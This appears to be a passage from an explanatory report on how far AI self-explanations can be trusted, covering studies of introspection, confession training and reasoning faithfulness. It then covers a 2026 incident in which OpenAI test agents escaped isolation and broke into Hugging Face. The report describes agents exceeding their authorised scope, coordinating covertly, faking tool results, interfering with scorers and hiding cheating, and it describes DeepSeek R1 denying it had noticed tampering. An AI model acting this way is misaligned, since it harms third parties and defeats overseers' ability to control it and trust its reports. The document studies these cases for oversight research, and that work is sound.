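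A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no match. Common sense doesn't explain the 0.54 and 0.50, because when the researchers asked the original models the same questions, without having shown them the characters' choices, their answers had correlations of only 0.10 and −0.01 with the trained models' weights. For the new characters, common sense could explain part of the match, since a model may both choose and describe what most people would want.

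Plunkett and colleagues note that the best comparable result for people is a correlation of about 0.80. But even when the correlation across hundreds of weights is high, individual reports can still be far off. If the weights are spread evenly between −100 and 100, always guessing zero gives a typical error of about 58 points. Reports with a correlation of 0.54 would reduce that to about 49 points, and reports with a correlation of 0.74 to about 39. If the refund agent reported giving the postcode a weight of zero, the real weight could easily be 40.

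The weights are estimated from only 50 choices per character, so they contain errors, and the reports may be somewhat more accurate than these figures suggest. The researchers don't claim that the models introspected. Training a model to choose like Macbeth may also have taught it to describe Macbeth's tastes.

### Does the account help anyone predict the agent?

An account can be useful even if nobody knows how the model produced it. One measure of its usefulness is simulatability, or how well someone who has read the account can predict the agent's behaviour in new cases. The refund agent's auditor could ask two groups to predict the agent's decisions on new claims, and give the account to only one group.

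Mayne and colleagues ran this kind of test on 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model answered a yes-or-no question, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its answer. Five other language models then predicted its answer for a similar case that differed in one or two details. They made each prediction both with and without the explanation. The score is

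(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without),

which is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers. If accuracy rises from 80% to 85%, the score is 0.05/0.20, or 25%.

Every model's explanations helped across 7,000 pairs of cases, with scores from 11% to 37%. The gains were largest for diabetes diagnosis (43% on average) and smallest for moral dilemmas (6%). *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested human readers as well as language models, and Mayne and colleagues describe its results as positive too.

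Some explanations made predictions worse. In 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it would not intervene when the numbers were equal. When the men and women were swapped, it swerved into the men.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested harder cases and got a less favourable result. They searched for unexpected behaviour in models' replies to real users' prompts, then edited the prompts to find the cause. For example, Gemma-3-27B misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed two variables from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake only once in 30.

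The researchers trained models to explain such behaviour. The explanations helped weak predictors anticipate the effect of an edit, but misled strong ones with confident details that were often wrong. Three tools that read a model's internal activity did not help predictors.

The two studies probably got different results because they used different kinds of cases. A patient's record is a short list of relevant facts, and a model's explanation can include the ones that mattered. Karvonen and colleagues picked strange-looking behaviour, and its cause was often a detail few people would think to mention. Most of the refund agent's claims resemble the patients' records, but the decisions that lead someone to call an auditor may be more like the misread code.

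The studies also conflict on whether a model has information about itself that outsiders can't get. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer, and the scores fell by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. But the replacement came from a model explaining its own answer, not from an outsider that had studied the first model. Karvonen and colleagues made the fairer comparison by training two small models on the same records of how one of them behaved. The other model predicted that behaviour as well as the model itself did. For now, an auditor has little reason to prefer an agent's predictions about itself to those of another model trained on its log.

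### Training models to admit misconduct

In December 2025, OpenAI researchers described training a model to write a "confession" after its main answer. *Split Personality Training* (2026) explains that the researchers rewarded the confession's honesty separately from the answer's task performance. A model can therefore admit to taking a shortcut without losing the reward for its answer. The same paper reports that the confessions missed few cases of misbehaviour.

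A low rate of missed admissions isn't enough on its own, since a model that confessed after every answer would miss nothing. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, used a score that also penalises false admissions:

√(share of real influences admitted × share of other cases with no false admission).

A model that always reports an influence scores zero. One that reports 80% of real influences and falsely reports one in 10% of other cases scores √(0.8 × 0.9), or about 0.85.

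Hase and Potts added cues to questions, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is X", and checked whether each cue changed the model's answer. Another model read the first model's reasoning and predicted what the answer would have been without the cue. If the prediction was wrong, the first model rewrote its reasoning to say whether the cue had influenced its answer. The researchers then trained the first model to produce reasoning like the successful rewrites and to avoid the misleading originals.

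This training raised the score by 35 points for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The improvement did not carry over to cues that argued *against* an answer. On more varied questions without planted cues, the training made the model's answers only 2 percentage points easier to predict. A model can evidently become much better at reporting one kind of influence without becoming much more transparent in general.

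Most training of this kind also needs someone who already knows the truth, because the trainer can only reward an honest confession if they can recognise it. The training therefore mainly covers misconduct that somebody could have caught anyway. Models may still become more honest in cases the training didn't cover. *Split Personality Training* describes earlier work in which models that learned to admit simple factual mistakes also became more likely to admit hidden goals.

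Training can also have side effects on the agent's behaviour. Plunkett and colleagues mention a widespread worry that training a model directly on its written reasoning could teach it to deceive, which is a reason for caution about the method of Hase and Potts. *Split Personality Training* avoids changing the agent's behaviour by putting the honest reporter in a small set of extra weights, which the operator switches off while the agent works.

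Feng and colleagues made models' admissions of failure more consistent without rewarding those admissions. During training, they penalised the model for drifting from its original behaviour on failed attempts. Retrained models differed much less in how often they admitted failure. The small models became worse at the task, but those with 7 billion parameters became slightly better.

### Why incomplete reasoning is still worth reading

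According to Young, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI have argued that written reasoning can be very informative for monitoring even if it doesn't mirror the model's internal process. An investigator can take leads from the reasoning and then test them.

Aditya and Gerson gave DeepSeek R1 a mathematics test, during which it found a note from a supposed earlier copy of itself. In the note, the copy claimed to have secretly made the questions easier so that no one could accurately assess the model for use in autonomous weapons. When the researchers asked R1 whether it had noticed anything suspicious, it said no in 46.9% of runs.

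R1's reasoning pointed to a real cause of the denials that the investigators might not have guessed. Opposition to weapons would have been an obvious explanation, but the reasoning often included remarks such as "We are the same model, so we must be consistent". When the researchers attributed the tampering to a whistleblowing employee instead of an earlier copy of R1, the rate of denial fell to 7.4%, a much larger drop than in other models. In another test, they repeatedly removed sentences about the earlier copy as R1 wrote its reasoning and had it write replacements, which reduced the rate to 33.0%.

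How much an auditor can learn from such text depends on how often the model mentions what influenced it. Suppose it mentions the postcode in 70% of the decisions that the postcode influenced and in 5% of the others. A mention then multiplies the odds that the postcode influenced the decision by 14, and no mention divides them by about 3. If the model mentions the postcode in only 25% of influenced decisions, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did with hints, and still in 5% of the others, a mention multiplies the odds by 5, but no mention divides them by less than 1.3.

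A model may also acknowledge some kinds of influence far more often than others. Young cites a study of 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. An auditor who tested it only with harmful hints would trust it far too much when it didn't mention other influences.

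## What could investigators learn from the records of the July 2026 Hugging Face break-in?

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software when some of the agents got out of their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No person had told them to, and investigators had to work out why they did it, mostly from what the agents had written.

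The test was ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must break into software through one specified weakness and bring back a "flag", data proving that it got in. A program called the scorer decides whether the agent passed. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which were meant to be isolated from one another. Some had unintentionally been given impossible tasks.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, report that about 1,200 agents found an unauthorised message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files there by 13 July. About 700 of these agents joined the attack. Most ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model whose cyber safeguards OpenAI had switched off for the test.

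### Who chose the records

| Investigator | Records | Who selected them | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood | About 1,300 transcripts with the agents' written reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from the board | OpenAI | The models' training, nearly everything before 7 July, and transcripts of the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems |
| OpenAI | Its own transcripts, system logs and training records | OpenAI | An outside check on most of its findings |
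| Hugging Face | About 17,600 actions by the attackers | Hugging Face | Actions it could not recover |

Three people, two from METR and one from Redwood, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They could request data but not search OpenAI's systems themselves. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report and limited them to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning.

During its first two visits, the team had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. To see how much was missing, the team drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the agents that wrote them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the team could trace only three of those to a transcript. OpenAI repeated the check on about 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

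For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts selected by a simple search for the board's name. The team already had some of them. It then traced 99 of 100 randomly chosen board messages to agents in the enlarged set. One miss in 100 gives 95% confidence that agents in the set wrote at least 95% of the board's messages. But many transcripts had gaps, so the team estimated that it had covered a little over 90% of the activity on the board.

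The check was possible because the board and the transcripts were separate records. But the board was not a fully independent record, because the agents wrote it and, before OpenAI copied it, some of them had gained administrator access to the system that stored it. METR's team thought it unlikely that agents had changed the messages but couldn't rule it out.

Agents faked tool results in at least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" appears to have printed "SPOOFTEST". The team found only small, obvious tests of faking, and noticed them because the transcripts still showed the agents' preparations and reasoning.

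OpenAI's technical report states that none of the tampering OpenAI observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. That conflicts with the METR team's finding unless those logs differ from the transcripts the team received. Neither organisation says that they do, and the team guessed that a grader would have used the same transcripts.

### Who read them

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens. Even at one million tokens each, the whole set would take a person reading 250 words a minute about 65,000 hours, or more than 30 working years. The team read selected passages and used GPT-5.6 Sol for the rest, with about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI.

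GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models behind the attack. The team found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. One agent had labelled a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code as temporary diagnostics, and the model's write-up didn't make clear that the label was deceptive. The model also missed a large amount of data when preparing an early chart, and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The team didn't catch the model lying but wasn't confident that they would have noticed a lie.

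These errors matter most for claims that something didn't happen, because a missed passage leaves nothing to check. The team's first search for deception missed the faked tool results.

### Did the agents want the answers or the scorer?

METR's team concluded that the agents seemed to attack Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked rather than to steal answers, but OpenAI describes the agents as trying to find or steal solutions. Hugging Face had also inferred that the agents expected to find reference solutions on its platform, according to the timeline quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

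The agents' actions count against the simplest version of the theft explanation, that they attacked Hugging Face just to get their flags. Within hours of the board's first message, agents there had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. Those who knew this method kept looking for another way to pass because they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained by the wrong method. OpenAI ran no such check, so they could have passed by submitting the flags they had.

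An "answer" could also mean a worked solution, an attack through the specified weakness that even a suspicious scorer would accept. Many agents were confident that their task was impossible, which gave them little reason to look for a worked solution. OpenAI's figures fit this. No model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, yet those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. But a task that no OpenAI model has solved may still have a solution, and an agent could hope that somebody had published it.

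The messages also suggest that the agents broke into Hugging Face for reasons to do with the scorer. From the evening of 9 July until the attack began, most activity on the board went into three projects: replacing the target software with an easier version, altering transcripts, and interfering with the grading. Some agents risked failing their own tasks so that others could learn how the scorer ran. Taking that risk is better evidence of their aims than a stated reason, because they stood to lose by it. But this evidence shows what the agents were working on before the attack, and they could have had an additional reason for breaking into Hugging Face.

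The team relied on written reasoning for the attack itself. GPT-5.6 Sol read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, on the morning of 11 July, and listed every reason it found.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
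| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target software | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

At least 86 of the 100 agents must have had both of the first two reasons, since 97 had one and 89 had the other. When the model picked one main reason for each agent, about 60 wanted to understand the scorer and about 30 wanted solutions or records of attempts. The two groups would be equal if about 15 agents moved from the first to the second. The team didn't have time to check the labels carefully and gives no error rate, so it is hard to say whether labeling errors could explain the difference.

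The categories also overlap, because a record of another agent's attempt might contain a solution or reveal how the scorer judged the attempt. The agent that founded the board prompted the search for a way into Hugging Face on 9 July, after it found a restricted dataset of another model's attempts at a similar test. It thought the dataset might be useful, which is consistent with either motive. Two days later, an agent that became one of the attack's main coordinators reasoned, "Even if all failed, logs could have novel exploration." METR's team says agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help them.

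The agents' use of the stolen data might have settled the question, but most of the important agents stopped before using any. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at the same moment, including all the main attack coordinators the team had identified. The team doesn't know why. One agent that had organised much of the earlier work lost interest after others found no link between Hugging Face's systems and the target software. This suggests that it was pursuing the evaluation's machinery more than the datasets, which were still available. But its transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may just have run out of time.

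The team also couldn't rerun the agents with one motive removed, because OpenAI had locked away the research model. Even that experiment might have been hard to interpret, because removing one motive may change little when another is enough to produce the same behavior, as with Kimi's warnings to investors.

The theory that many agents mainly wanted solutions is therefore less well supported than the team's, but the records don't contradict it. The team wrote that the agents "seemed" to be after the scorer, which is about as strong a claim as the evidence supports.

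### Knowledge, cooperation and concealment

All three groups of investigators concluded that the agents were trying to beat the test. But METR and OpenAI did not reach that conclusion independently. OpenAI used the METR team's findings in its report and commented on the team's drafts. The team didn't see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims.

One agent obtained a key that would have let it delete Hugging Face's working machines. It decided on ethical grounds not to use the key that way, though it kept exploring the company's systems. This contradicts the idea that this agent wanted to do as much damage as possible. The investigators found no sign that the other agents wanted to either, but that is weaker evidence.

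The records show that at least some of the agents knew they weren't allowed to do this. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The team found no agent that had concluded the attack was an intended part of its task. It searched only 10 to 30 transcripts for this, so it can't say what share of the 700 agents knew.

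The evidence of cooperation is stronger. The team could trace messages from the agents that wrote them to the agents that read and used them. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% took part in it. Participation rose quickly after one agent posted that it had gained access to Hugging Face's files and another confirmed it. This evidence contradicts the idea that hundreds of agents discovered the same weaknesses and acted separately, though they may have coordinated less effectively than their talk of teams, owners and vetoes suggests.

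Concealment is harder to assess. Both reports say that the agents tried to fool automated scorers and rarely tried to deceive people. The agents' reasoning and faked tool results are direct evidence that they tried to fool the scorers. The evidence about deceiving people comes mainly from searches that found little, apart from a few cases such as the misleading label on the change to Hugging Face's code. The records neither support nor contradict a wider plan to deceive people. They also don't show whether an agent erased part of its own transcript, since a successful deletion might leave nothing to find.

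In this case, the agents' written reasoning may be more trustworthy than the record of their actions. The team searched for attempts to fake reasoning to fool the scorer and found none, and some agents seem to have assumed that the scorer wouldn't read their reasoning. This makes deliberate faking less likely, but written reasoning can still leave out what influenced a decision.

### What Hugging Face's records added

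Hugging Face discovered the break-in first and attributed it to an autonomous AI agent system before OpenAI came forward (Axios, *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach*, 2026). Hugging Face didn't publicly identify whose system it was.

On 19 July, OpenAI received an alert about its own systems with no apparent link to Hugging Face. The next day, it found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own investigation, which had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same storage account. These matches, which neither company could have found from its own files alone, make it very unlikely that the two incidents were unrelated.

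The two sets of records also agree on timing. In noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, 7,677 of the roughly 17,600 recovered actions fall on 11 July, the day messages on the board peaked. The match is useful support, but Hugging Face reconstructed the actions from the agent's logs on a code sandbox, according to skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. An outside investigator was therefore still relying partly on records the attack had produced.

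In its timeline, Hugging Face described the attacker as a single autonomous agent driven by several OpenAI models. The board and transcripts later showed that there were about 700 participants. The actions Hugging Face recovered may all have been real, but they weren't enough to show how many agents had chosen to take part.

### Which conclusions changed

In the transcripts that METR's team read in August, many agents discussed at length how to hide their cheating from the scorer. For those agents, the transcripts contradict a late-July report by Fortune (2026) that the models may not have considered their work cheating.

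The team also initially misread "PHASEONE", a word that appeared throughout the messages, as a stage in one of the agents' projects. On its third visit, it learned that this was the name of an agent, usually the one that had organised much of the work. On the same visit, it found that agents had succeeded in faking tool results, and it obtained enough transcripts to trace the large projects from start to finish. If the team had published after its first two days, as originally planned, it would have missed all of this.

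It did not investigate how the models came to behave this way, because its agreement with OpenAI excluded that question. OpenAI's own review found that agents increasingly probed systems outside their tasks during one of the training runs behind the research model. Training sometimes rewarded this probing. One agent had to recreate a hidden program, found a way to copy it, and was rewarded for the copy. OpenAI concludes that rewards like this reinforced the behaviour. That is plausible, but the model may also have probed more because it was becoming more capable, and the published evidence doesn't separate the two explanations.

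After the incident, OpenAI created a new test and found that models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software used in its public products. So the setup of the original test probably mattered a good deal, though OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary and METR's team did not check them. METR has proposed that independent investigators should be able to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs. According to The Decoder, METR expects that this tracing could take weeks or months.
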